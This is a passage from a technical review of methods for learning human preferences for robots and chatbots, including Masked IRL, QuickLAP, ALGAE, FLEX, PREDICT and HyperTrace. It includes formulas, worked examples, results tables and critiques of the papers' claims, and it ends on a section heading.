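| Model first writes down the preference it infers | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Researchers supply the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

For simple rules about objects, models make few errors when they are given the preference, and most of their errors otherwise come from inferring it. Rules about order are harder, and models make almost ten errors per plan even when given the true preference. Having the model write down the preference helps, but Xu and colleagues found that much of the gain comes from asking it to think about the preference, even if it outputs only the plan.

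A written rule should also carry over to new rooms, and it mostly does if the input is accurate. For preferences about order, GPT-5.5's accuracy in inferring the rule was about 9 percentage points lower when the new task took place in a different room from the demonstrations. Accuracy fell by 16 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which worked from video. However, these plans contain steps such as "wash" and "cut" and do not specify how the robot moves. A rule such as "stay well away from the laptop" still needs something to specify the distance.

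### From the sentence to a reward

A reward function can do this, because it scores every point on a path. Hwang and colleagues developed Masked IRL for the robot arm that carries a mug. Each state consists of the 19 numbers that describe the gripper, the person, the laptop and the table. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-5 completes a vague command by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. The comparison follows ALGAE, the method that Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*.
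2. GPT-4o decides for each of the 19 numbers whether it matters for the completed command. The answers form a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if number j matters and 0 if it does not.
3. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward r(s, ℓ) from the demonstrations, with an added penalty if the reward depends on numbers that the mask marks as irrelevant.

The penalty is

L_mask = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s⁽ʲ⁾, ℓ) − r(s, ℓ) | ]

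The sums run over the states s in a demonstration and the 19 numbers j, and E is the average over demonstrations. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of s in which a random amount between 0 and 1 has changed number j and nothing else. If the command is about the laptop and the reward changes when the person's position does, the penalty grows. Changes due to the laptop's position cost nothing, because 1 − mⱼ is zero. Training minimises the sum

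J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_IRL is small when the reward makes the recorded trajectories probable, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and λ = 1 on the real robot.

Penalising the use of numbers marked irrelevant has an advantage over deleting them when the mask is wrong. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant. If the position is deleted, the reward function can't learn to avoid the laptop, however much data it is trained on. With the penalty, it still can if the demonstrations are strong enough evidence. As an invented example, let L_IRL be 5 for a reward that ignores the laptop and 2 for one that uses its position, and let using the position add 0.2 to L_mask. With λ = 10, ignoring the laptop gives J = 5 and using its position gives J = 2 + 10 × 0.2 = 4, so minimising J selects the right reward despite the wrong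 mask. With λ = 20, using the position gives J = 6, so minimising J selects the reward that ignores the laptop.

### How accurate the masks were

GPT-5's completed commands averaged 76.4% accuracy over five rounds of queries. Hwang and colleagues trained on the commands from the most accurate round. A robot in someone's home couldn't pick out that round because it wouldn't have the correct commands to compare against.

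They also compared GPT-4o's masks with the correct ones, using precision (the share of numbers marked as relevant that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant numbers that the mask includes).

| Command | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Completing the command removed many irrelevant numbers from the mask. Recall fell slightly, contrary to the claim in the original table's caption that all measures improved. The fall is about as large as the uncertainty in the figures, so it may be due to chance, but wrong completions could also explain it. Given a vague "stay away", the model includes several objects, whereas a wrong completion such as "stay away from the table" can exclude the laptop altogether, an error that deletion makes permanent.

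### What the soft penalty achieved

In simulation, a preference could be for, against or neutral on each of five features, such as the distance to the laptop or the tilt of the mug. Excluding the preference that was neutral on all five left 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned and true rewards gave the same ranking of two trajectories.

Masked IRL did at least as well as a baseline that received the command but no mask, and up to 15% better. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to do equally well, and deletion needed up to 33% more. Deletion did poorly with GPT-4o's masks and fell further behind as the number of demonstrations grew, as one would expect if the problem was missing information rather than too little data. With vague commands, clarification and the penalty together gave 21.4% higher agreement on new preferences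 than the baseline without either.

Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by moving the real arm by hand. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose from a set of recorded trajectories, and measured how much true reward was lost compared with the best possible choice. Compared with the baseline, this loss was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower with correct masks, so better masks would still help, even with the soft penalty. MIT's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the arm also wiped a table and handed over a bag of chips, and that the researchers plan to add cameras.

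The cameras matter for the drill and the laptop. Masked IRL can avoid a laptop in a new position, but it cannot represent a drill because its state includes only the gripper, one person, one laptop and one table. PLGA handles new objects by asking a language model about their names, and a reward function needs a similar step before "avoid electronics" can cover objects that were not in the demonstrations. Masked IRL also needs a hint from the user, even if only "stay away", whereas PLGA can start from the task instruction alone.

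### Weighing words against a push

A person can also correct a robot while it is working, by pushing the arm or turning the wheel and saying something at the same time. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the physical correction and the words in a single update of the reward.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to traffic cones and lane alignment. When the driver steers away from a cone, the program calculates the change ΔΦᵢ in each feature i between the planned and the corrected trajectory. The correction may increase the distance to the cone by 0.4 and reduce lane alignment by 0.3. A method that learns only from the correction would raise the weight for cone distance but also lower the weight for lane alignment, a change the driver never intended.

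QuickLAP gives GPT-4o the driver's words and the feature changes. One query selects the features that the words are about. Another proposes a change μᵢ to each weight and states a confidence mᵢ between 0 and 1. The new weight is

wᵢ + (σᵢ² · ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ · σᵢ² + 1)

The uncertainty σᵢ² shrinks as the confidence grows. With the simplest settings, it is ((1 − mᵢ) / mᵢ)². The number Λᵢ is about 1 for features that the words concern and a million for the others, whose weights therefore barely move unless the stated confidence is almost exactly 1. For a feature that the words do concern, the formula divides the influence as follows:

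| Stated confidence | Weight on the words (μᵢ) | Weight on the correction (ΔΦᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Suppose the driver says "Stay away from the cones", and GPT-4o proposes an increase of 2 with a confidence of 0.9. The weight for cones rises by 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0.4 ≈ 1.98. If the driver says "Be careful" and GPT-4o proposes 0.5 with a confidence of 0.2, the weight rises by 0.41, mostly because of the steering. QuickLAP also limits each proposed change to five times the size of ΔΦᵢ, so a remark about something that the correction did not affect does not change the reward.

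In the simulations, the error is the squared difference between the learned and true weights after scaling. In a task with a robot arm, it was 0.102 with corrections alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. The driving scenes gave more varied results:

| Scene | Corrections alone | QuickLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cone | 0.692 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.450 | 0.347 | 23% |
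| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.319 | 0.206 | 35% |

The abstract of the version that Abi Nader and colleagues published in 2026 reports a reduction of "over 70%", which fits the two simplest driving scenes but not the other two or the arm. Even vague words reduced the error, which averaged 0.514 across the driving scenes with corrections alone, 0.277 with "Be careful" and 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone".

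In simulation, updating the reward from the words but not the correction was about as accurate as full QuickLAP, with an error of 0.043 for the arm. But GPT-4o still received the feature changes in this version, and it often misread vague remarks without them. The simulated remarks were also easy to match to features.

In a study with 15 non-experts at a steering wheel, people gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which corresponds to no single feature. QuickLAP had a lower error than both the words-only version (p = 0.015) and corrections alone (p = 0.040). Participants ranked it above both and found it more understandable than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. QuickLAP also coped when one participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle and when another said "coin" instead of "cone".

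The participants taught a driving style that the researchers had shown them, so the study does not test whether QuickLAP can infer what people want for themselves. QuickLAP also depends on GPT-4o's confidence being roughly right, which Abi Nader and colleagues assume but did not test directly. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the physical correction has almost no influence, so an overconfident misreading by GPT-4o would override it.

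### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

Some ambiguities remain no matter how often a person corrects the robot by pushing it. If a cup stands next to a laptop, pushing the arm away from one also moves it away from the other, so the robot can't tell which one the person wants it to avoid. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement, and the person moves virtual objects until that movement is acceptable.

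They tested this with a cup beside the laptop and a hidden preference for avoiding only the laptop. None of their models learned from corrections of the arm that the laptop was the problem, and all predicted high costs around the place where both objects had stood. When the laptop moved and the arm's path stayed the same, a model that used hand-designed descriptions of where each object was relative to the gripper learned a cost close to the true one. Two models that had to work out these relations themselves marked too wide an area as costly.

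Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. In the walk to the bin, a person would move the drill aside until the straight path was acceptable. That would show that the drill caused the detour, rather than a chair beside it, for example, but the robot would still need to learn whether the person minds electronics or sharp tools.

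## Testing a proposed preference against the demonstrations

PLGA never checks whether the preference it has chosen predicts what the person did. If GPT-4 answered "avoid clothing" but the person had walked straight over the shirt, comparing the two would expose the mistake.

ALGAE, another 2024 method, learns a reward, so a program can calculate what someone pursuing that reward would do and compare it with the demonstration. Peng and colleagues developed it partly because their earlier language-guided methods could not learn an objective that explains a person's behaviour.

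### How ALGAE finds a missing feature

In ALGAE, the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features:

R(τ) = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(τ)

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over all states of the trajectory, such as the summed distance to a stove, and wᵢ is its weight. The aim is to find the features and weights that are most probable given the demonstrations. Since nobody can list all possible features in advance, ALGAE starts with a short list and extends it in rounds:

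1. A program finds the best trajectory under the current features and weights.
2. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, receives this trajectory and the demonstration, together with a description of the scene and the features already on the list. The prompt calls the robot's trajectory incorrect and asks for one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
3. The model writes code that computes the new feature from the recorded positions.
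4. Inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights of all features again, using the exponential choice model.
5. The program finds the new best trajectory and compares it with the demonstration. If they are close enough, ALGAE stops. Otherwise it starts another round.

PLGA's prompt includes only the fact that two walks differed, but ALGAE's includes both routes, so the model can work out which object the person avoided. In each round, ALGAE compares the demonstration with the robot's best path so far, which already reflects the features found in earlier rounds, whereas Masked IRL always uses the shortest path.

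### One round on a grid with a stove

In one of the tasks, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid and should keep away from a stove. In an invented example, the agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner and the stove is in the centre. The person demonstrates a path along the top edge and down the right edge, which takes the minimum of eight moves. The robot knows one feature, the straight-line distance to the goal, with a weight of −1.

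| Route | Total distance to goal | Total distance to stove | Reward before the round | Reward after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase through the centre | 26 | 15 | −26 | −11 |
| Along the top, down the right | 29 | 21 | −29 | −8 |

The staircase route is best under the first reward, so the robot would pass over the stove. GPT-4o receives the staircase route and the person's route and should propose the distance to the stove. Suppose the new fit keeps the weight on goal distance at −1 and gives stove distance a weight of +1. The person's route is then better than the staircase route, and no other eight-move route beats it.

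The mirror-image route, down the left edge and along the bottom, has the same two totals, so it is equally good. If the robot picks that route, it will enter different squares from the person but satisfy the same preference.

### What the demonstrations added

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on three grid tasks and four tasks with a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. Each task had one hidden preference. After learning from the demonstrations, the robot had to plan in five new scenes, in which either the goal or the relevant object had moved. The score is the true reward of its trajectory, rescaled so that the worst possible trajectory gets 0 and the best gets 1.

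To measure how much the person's behaviour helped, the researchers also had GPT-4o propose all features at once from a description of the task and the scene. In another version, the model also proposed the weights. The table shows the scores when the goals were moved.

| What matters in the task | ALGAE | Features from the description | Features and weights from the description | Random trajectory |
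|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the stove | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Avoid the lava | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reach the water | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to the human | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Common sense alone helps a robot somewhat, since even the rewards written without any demonstrations were clearly better than chance. But demonstrations improved the rewards a lot, most of all with the laptop. A reward that used raw positions instead of named features scored between 0.35 and 0.60, about the same as a random trajectory.

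The exception was the distance to the human, where a reward written entirely by the model did as well as ALGAE. The two also tied at 0.53 when the human had moved. Peng and colleagues do not explain this result. They describe the upright cup as the task where ALGAE had little advantage, although their figures show a clear lead there.

The rewards that GPT-4o wrote from the description included many irrelevant features. These do harm because a few demonstrations are not enough to establish that a feature is irrelevant. Suppose the invented grid has a ball in its bottom left corner. The person's route along the top and right edges stays far from the ball, so a reward that includes distance to the ball may give that distance a positive weight. The robot would then detour around the harmless ball when the goal moves.

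On a real Spot robot, the hidden preferences were to stand in the right place to grip a watering can, to hold the can at the right height above a plant, and to keep a wet rag away from a textbook. With three demonstrations of each, ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation. Clutter made the rewards written from the description worse, because they included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene. The robot could choose only among positions that the researchers considered safe, so the test does not show what a badly wrong reward would have done.

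### Deciding when to stop

ALGAE's main weakness is the comparison that ends the search. In the simulations, the program measured the difference between the robot's trajectory and the demonstration using the true features, which the researchers had defined. A robot in someone's home would not have these, because they are what it is trying to find. The experiments therefore only partly support the abstract's claim that ALGAE can recognise when features are missing "without any human input". GPT-4o named and programmed the features by itself, but the program used the true features to decide whether one was still missing.

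This also affects the comparison with features from the description. ALGAE could stop as soon as it had found the right feature, so it avoided collecting irrelevant ones. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the stopping test instead of the demonstrations. To separate the two, the researchers could have let the other versions stop in the same way, or run ALGAE for a fixed number of rounds.

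If the robot compares only the features it already knows, it may stop searching too early. Suppose the distance to the goal in the invented grid is counted in steps instead of along a straight line. The distances along every eight-move route then add up to 36, so the staircase matches the person's route perfectly on this measure and the robot never looks for the stove.

If ALGAE compares the squares instead, it may never stop. Even after ALGAE has found the stove, the robot might take the mirror-image route, which shares only the start and the goal with the person's. ALGAE would count this as a failure and query GPT-4o for another feature, and GPT-4o might well return the ball. Peng and colleagues say that in practice a person should judge whether the robot's behaviour is right. That would be reliable but would require the human input that ALGAE was meant to avoid.

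Adding features is also not always the right repair. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which can add a feature, make an existing one more general or remove an irrelevant one. The robot learns which features to change from a person's spoken or typed correction and uses demonstrations only to fit the weights. In a simulated kitchen, for example, a reward based on the distance to the stove had to be extended to other hot appliances, such as a kettle. A version of ALGAE that also received the corrections served as one of the baselines:

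| Change the reward needed | ALGAE | FLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalise a feature | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Remove a feature | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Generalizing from the drill to the laptop requires the same step from one object to a category. Over five successive stages of corrections, ALGAE's performance fell because irrelevant features accumulated. Participants in a 12-person study also rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006).

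However, FLEX leaves the decision about each change to GPT-4o. Unlike CLIPR, which checks its written rules against earlier behaviour, FLEX does not check whether the edited features explain that behaviour better.

### Splitting, refining and validating preferences

PREDICT tests preferences as sentences instead of weights. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wanted to improve on methods such as PLGA that infer a preference in a single step. Theirs has three parts:

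- **Refining.** An agent attempts the task with the current list of preferences, and a language model revises the list after each mismatch with the user's trajectory, up to three times.
- **Splitting.** The model breaks compound preferences into parts, so that one wrong part does not discredit the rest. "Avoid electronics and walk near the wall" would become two preferences.
- **Validating.** For each part, the model rates every relevant example of the user's behaviour from −2 (strongly contradicts the preference) to +2 (strongly confirms it). PREDICT removes a part if its average is below 0.25, provided there are at least two examples, or three in the grid task.

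Refining tests a prediction, because the agent acts on the list and the result either matches the user's trajectory or does not. Validating depends on the language model's reading of the examples, and averaging its ratings can count against a preference that is true but rarely relevant. Suppose a person took five walks and only one led past a drill. If the model rates that walk +1 for "avoid electronics" and the other four 0, the average is 0.2 and PREDICT deletes the preference even though it is correct. Averaging only over walks with electronics would prevent this.

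The grid experiment had ten simulated users, each with two likes, two dislikes and five examples. The agent had to collect the objects the user would have collected. The overlap in the table is the number of correctly inferred preferences divided by the number of distinct preferences across the inferred and true lists. If the model infers four preferences and three are right, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.60. If two are right, it is 2/6, or 0.33.

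| Method | Overlap with true preferences | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| PREDICT with one comparison and no validation | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| PREDICT without validation | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| Full PREDICT | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| True preferences | 1.00 | 2.06 |

Validation raised the reward by 7.0% of the gap between the reward with no preferences and the reward with the true ones. It hardly improved the list of preferences, and the rewards with and without validation each varied by about 0.15 between runs, so part of the gain may be due to chance. In the two writing tasks, the results table gives gains of 5.2% for emails and 1.6% for summaries, though the text swaps these figures. The average gain from refining was 9.0% across the three tasks. Splitting made the results in the writing tasks more consistent but not clearly better.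 The grid task could not test splitting because each of its preferences already had only one part.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for the small effect of validation. Its method, PROSE, develops PREDICT further for writing tasks. Checking preferences across several samples improved PROSE's results by only 1.5% to 1.7%. The check removed wrong preferences, but most of these had made little difference to the text. Some, such as "be concise and direct", described what the language model does anyway, and others were so specific to one passage that they had no effect on later text. Similarly, removing a false preference such as "avoid stepping in puddles" would not change a robot's behaviour in tests if none of the test rooms contained a puddle.

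### Predicting behaviour the model has not seen

A reward or a sentence written to explain a demonstration will often fit that demonstration, so several newer systems set some behaviour aside and test whether the model's explanation also predicts it.

GRACE, a method developed at Apple (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), has a language model write the entire reward function as Python code, without a description of the task. The code should give high values to states from expert demonstrations and low values to states from random behaviour. A program finds the states where the code fails and returns them to the model, which revises the code. The best versions go into the next round.

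With eight expert trajectories per task, GRACE learned rewards that perfectly separated expert from random behaviour on held-out recordings in 20 simulated maze tasks. But a reward can pass this test and still train an agent poorly. In a task where the agent had to open a matching door, training with GRACE's reward gave a success rate of 0.35, compared with 0.79 for the true reward. An agent in training produces many nearly correct trajectories, which are harder to tell from expert ones than random behaviour is. GRACE can add these trajectories to its negative examples, which would make the test harder, but it did not do so in the maze tasks.

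Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, also had a language model write programs, but as explanations of how a person acts instead of what the person wants. Their system, ROTE, assigns each program λ a probability:

P(λ | observed actions) ∝ P(λ) · Π P(aₜ | oₜ, λ)

The product runs over all observed actions aₜ, and oₜ is what the person could observe at time t. Shorter programs start with higher probability, and programs that predict the actions well gain probability. ROTE then combines the most probable programs to predict what the person will do next.

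Ten people followed simple routines in a grid, such as patrolling it clockwise. ROTE predicted their next actions about as accurately as other people did, and more accurately than behavioural cloning or asking a language model directly. In a test with scripted agents, the researchers moved the agent to a new environment after 20 steps and kept the programs unchanged. ROTE became less accurate but still did better than the alternatives. People remained better than ROTE at predicting some goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all pink blocks to a corner.

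Testing in a new environment is close to what the robot with the can needs. But ROTE predicts only actions, and a program such as "go around the table's old position" may predict a habit perfectly without showing whether the person wants to keep it.

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation to preferences expressed in words. GPT-5 maintains five hypotheses about what a chatbot user likes, such as short answers with practical details. Each time the user chooses between several replies, GPT-5 estimates how attractive each reply would be under each hypothesis. The system then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the user's actual choice under that hypothesis. For the drill, the system would keep both "avoid electronics" and "avoid sharp tools" until a later walk made one more likely than the other.

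In tests, HyperTrace predicted each choice before it was given the answer. In conversations with 50 real users, it was right 61% of the time after 20 turns, while the best alternative reached 54%. With 50 simulated users, the figures were 38% and 30%.

Methods that predicted well did not always describe the user best. For the simulated users, another method scored slightly higher on how well its summary matched the user's stated profile (4.38 out of 5, against 4.36). When Shen and colleagues removed the step that skips uninformative turns such as greetings, prediction accuracy for real users fell from 61% to 51%, but the match with their profiles rose from 4.19 to 4.25. These differences in profile scores are small, but they are a reason not to treat accurate predictions as proof that a system has found the right preference.

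### Hypotheses that predict the same behaviour

Testing against behaviour cannot separate two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, which is another form of the identifiability problem. If a robot had ten recordings of each of the two walks, fitted its hypotheses to 16 and tested them on the other four, "avoid electronics" and "avoid sharp tools" would both pass. To separate them, the test recordings must include different objects, such as a laptop.

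The wrong hypothesis sometimes fits a demonstration better than the right one. In the invented grid with the stove in the centre and the ball in the bottom left corner, the person's route and its mirror image both avoid the stove, so "avoid the stove" can never give the person's route a probability above one half. Only the person's route avoids the ball, because the mirror image passes through the ball's corner. Under "avoid the ball", the probability of the person's route therefore approaches 1 as the weight on that preference increases. A program that ranked the two hypotheses only by their fit to this demonstration would choose "avoid the ball".

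The language model's common sense is useful here, since people have more reason to avoid a stove than a ball. ALGAE uses this common sense by prompting the model for the feature that best explains the difference, and the demonstrations then determine only how much weight that feature gets. But if the person cares about the ball, perhaps because it belongs to a dog that bites, the model will wrongly choose the stove. The demonstration will not correct this error, but a second one with the ball in the centre and the stove in the corner would.

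A further ambiguity concerns how much attention the person paid. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature an attention level βᵢ as well as a weight:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · wᵢ · φᵢ(τ))

Only the product of attention and weight affects the prediction. A person who cares a lot about the laptop (w = 5) but pays little attention to it while steering the robot (β = 0.1) behaves just like someone who cares little (w = 0.5) and pays full attention (β = 1). If attention is zero, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

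The ASQ method looks for relevant features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. If the cup passes the laptop at 10 cm in one demonstration and at 50 cm in the next, the robot tells the person it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that show this. If the distance still varies, the person probably does not care about it. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, ASQ recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with requests about randomly chosen features.

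## Where a language model's assumptions about people mislead it

When two preferences predict the same behaviour, as avoiding the stove and avoiding the ball did, the robot uses the language model's prior to choose between them. This lets it learn from a couple of demonstrations instead of hundreds. But it learns what most people would have meant by those demonstrations, which is wrong for people with unusual preferences.

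Suppose "avoid electronics" and "avoid sharp tools" are the only candidates left after the walks past the shirt and the drill, and the language model gives them prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both fit the walks equally well, so the probabilities do not change, and after two walks the robot concludes with 90% confidence that the person avoids electronics. This is correct for someone who does, but a person who avoids sharp tools would have taken the same routes. For that person, the robot will detour around laptops unnecessarily and walk over kitchen knives. PLGA's entropy rule would not make it ask, because the entropy is only 0.33 nats.

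If nine in ten people who walk like this avoid electronics, assuming that any one of them does is the best guess anyone could make from the same evidence. But the same one in ten will get the wrong behaviour from the robot in every room. If only half of these people avoid electronics, the robot will be just as confident but wrong about the other half.

In the ALGAE paper, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where the language model's prior agrees with the behaviour the person wants. In the grid tasks, they reinforce this prior by prompting GPT-4o to choose the most likely object if several explanations are possible. The limitation affects which feature the model proposes more than it affects inferring whether the person wants more or less of that feature. For example, if someone likes to stay close to the stove, inverse reinforcement learning can still give the distance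 to the stove a negative weight.

Few experiments with demonstrations test unusual preferences. PLGA's first nine tasks used common ones, and when preferences were personal, guessing them worked no better than ignoring them. Most of the evidence about atypical people comes from chat histories and choices between options.

### Unusual preferences in chat histories

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, tested whether chatbots can work out preferences that users reveal only in passing. They used GPT-5 to write chat histories for 1,000 invented users. In a typical conversation, a user asks for help with an email, and the email happens to mention what they like to eat. At the end of the history, the user asks a question, and the model has to pick the answer that suits this user from four reasonable ones. GPT-5 models were right 40% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give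 25%. (The abstract gives a range of 37% to 48% for frontier models.)

The benchmark also labels preferences as stereotypical or not. GPT-5 first wrote a preference for a user, then, given only that preference, described the person most likely to hold it. The preference is stereotypical if this description resembles the actual user and not stereotypical if it contradicts the user's profile. The table shows average accuracy over six OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

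| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 48.9% ± 5.7 |
| Neutral | 41.6% ± 3.3 |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% ± 5.0 |
| Stays the same | 40.1% ± 2.7 |
| Changes over time | 35.4% ± 10.5 |
| The user's own | 42.1% ± 4.9 |
| Someone else's, mentioned by the user | 17.5% ± 11.7 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what is typical of a population instead of on the individual's behaviour. The gap of 16 percentage points between the first and third rows fits this explanation. The researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without the history, but the history also includes details such as a user's job or background, from which a model can guess a typical preference. The gap could also arise because stereotypical preferences are easier to recognise in the text. Giving the models the background without the conversation that reveals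 the preference would separate the two explanations. The drop for changing preferences is smaller than its uncertainty, so it is weak evidence by itself.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 4,245 questions about chat histories, each with five possible answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The benchmark includes only questions that five validators had answered wrongly without the history, so the answer that seems most sensible in general is probably wrong, and a model that falls back on it will score below chance. GPT-5 scored 15.4% even on preferences that had not changed. These results show how models do when the common-sense answer is wrong, but not how often it is wrong for real users.

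All 25 models did even worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Because so many models showed the same drop, this is better evidence than the drop in PersonaMem-v2, but the effect is small compared with the difficulty of the questions about unchanged preferences.

### Stated and implied preferences

A model might also fail because it does not use the information it has about a person. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how clearly 100 users, again synthetic, expressed preferences in their chat histories. Some stated a preference directly or mentioned it while discussing something else. Others hinted at it with a rhetorical question or a metaphor, or revealed it only through experiences they described over several conversations. The researchers tried to exclude generic preferences, such as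 disliking fast food, because a model could get those right by common sense.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the answers, and its ratings fell as the preferences became more implicit and as unrelated conversations made the history longer. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Guo and colleagues suggest that the other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made little use of the preferences in open-ended answers, so how users had expressed them mattered less.

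The models also had to extend preferences to new areas. For example, someone who buys cosmetics that are kind to the environment and free of animal testing may want similar cleaning products. This resembles the step from the drill to the laptop. Ratings were lower for these extended preferences than for the original ones, but a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences raised them. With the reminder, five of the seven models were rated higher on extended preferences than they had been on the original ones without it, so these models could infer more than they did unprompted. For the two GPT-5 models, extended preferences remained harder even with the reminder.

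PLGA explicitly queries the language model for preferences, so its query already includes something like this reminder. A robot that receives only a task and a list of past demonstrations may not make the inference at all.

### Assumptions about what to ask

A model's assumptions also affect its questions. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had models discover a simulated user's preferences through conversation. The user, played by GPT-4o, had one to three hidden preferences and answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. The model could ask up to ten questions and succeeded if its final answer respected all the preferences.

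In one conversation, the user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, asked about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals before asking about dietary restrictions in its fifth. Success rates across all tasks, which included a guessing game and writing summaries, ranged from 32% to 98% and tended to fall as the number of hidden preferences rose. The four models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

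A robot that asks only "Do you want me to avoid electronics or clothing?" would also miss the preference of a person who avoids sharp tools. PLGA avoids this problem by asking for an open-ended description, which lets the person name a preference the model did not propose.

### The assumption that people choose rationally

To infer a preference, a model must also assume something about how people act on their preferences. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with choices.

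Their first experiment used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a certain 5 dollars or a 50% chance of 10 dollars. The models predicted what a person would choose. Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with people's actual choices and with a simple rational rule of always taking the gamble with the highest expected value. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step.

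| Source of the choices or predictions | Correlation with the rational rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The stronger GPT models predicted that people would follow the rule almost perfectly, but people do not. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions did not closely match either the rule or people's choices, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

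The other experiment is closer to the robot's task, because the models had to infer preferences from choices. It used 47 decisions from an earlier psychology study. In each decision, someone picks one group of sweets over others. The models compared the decisions two at a time and judged which was stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet, X. For example, taking X instead of both A and B is stronger evidence than taking X when nothing else is available.

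GPT-4o's ranking of the decisions had a correlation of 0.95 with a rational model's ranking and 0.97 with people's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, these figures fell to 0.74 and 0.87. GPT-4o therefore interprets other people's choices much as people do, and people also assume that others choose more rationally than they really do. The experiment had no true preferences to compare the rankings with, so the agreement doesn't show that either GPT-4o or people infer preferences correctly.

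This assumption leads the robot to mistake accidents for preferences. Suppose a person detours around the drill, and the robot considers only "avoid electronics" and "only length matters", with equal prior probability. In the worked example with the four candidates, the detour had a probability of 0.95 under the first preference and 0.12 under the second, so the probability of "avoid electronics" rises to 0.89. If the robot instead assumes that people respond twice as strongly to differences in reward, the probabilities of the detour become almost 1 and 0.02, and "avoid electronics" rises to 0.98. The same detour now has a 2% probability of being an accident, down from 11%.

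Liu and colleagues ran the inference experiment in April and May 2024, so it does not cover current models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on many of the classic experiments on human biases. In tasks about preferences, the models' own answers became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced. In tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational answers. These results suggest that newer models may no longer follow the 2024 pattern, but a model's own decisions need not match what it infers about people. Researchers would have to repeat Liu and colleagues' inference experiment on newer models to find out whether the pattern still holds.

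### Whose preferences the training text contains
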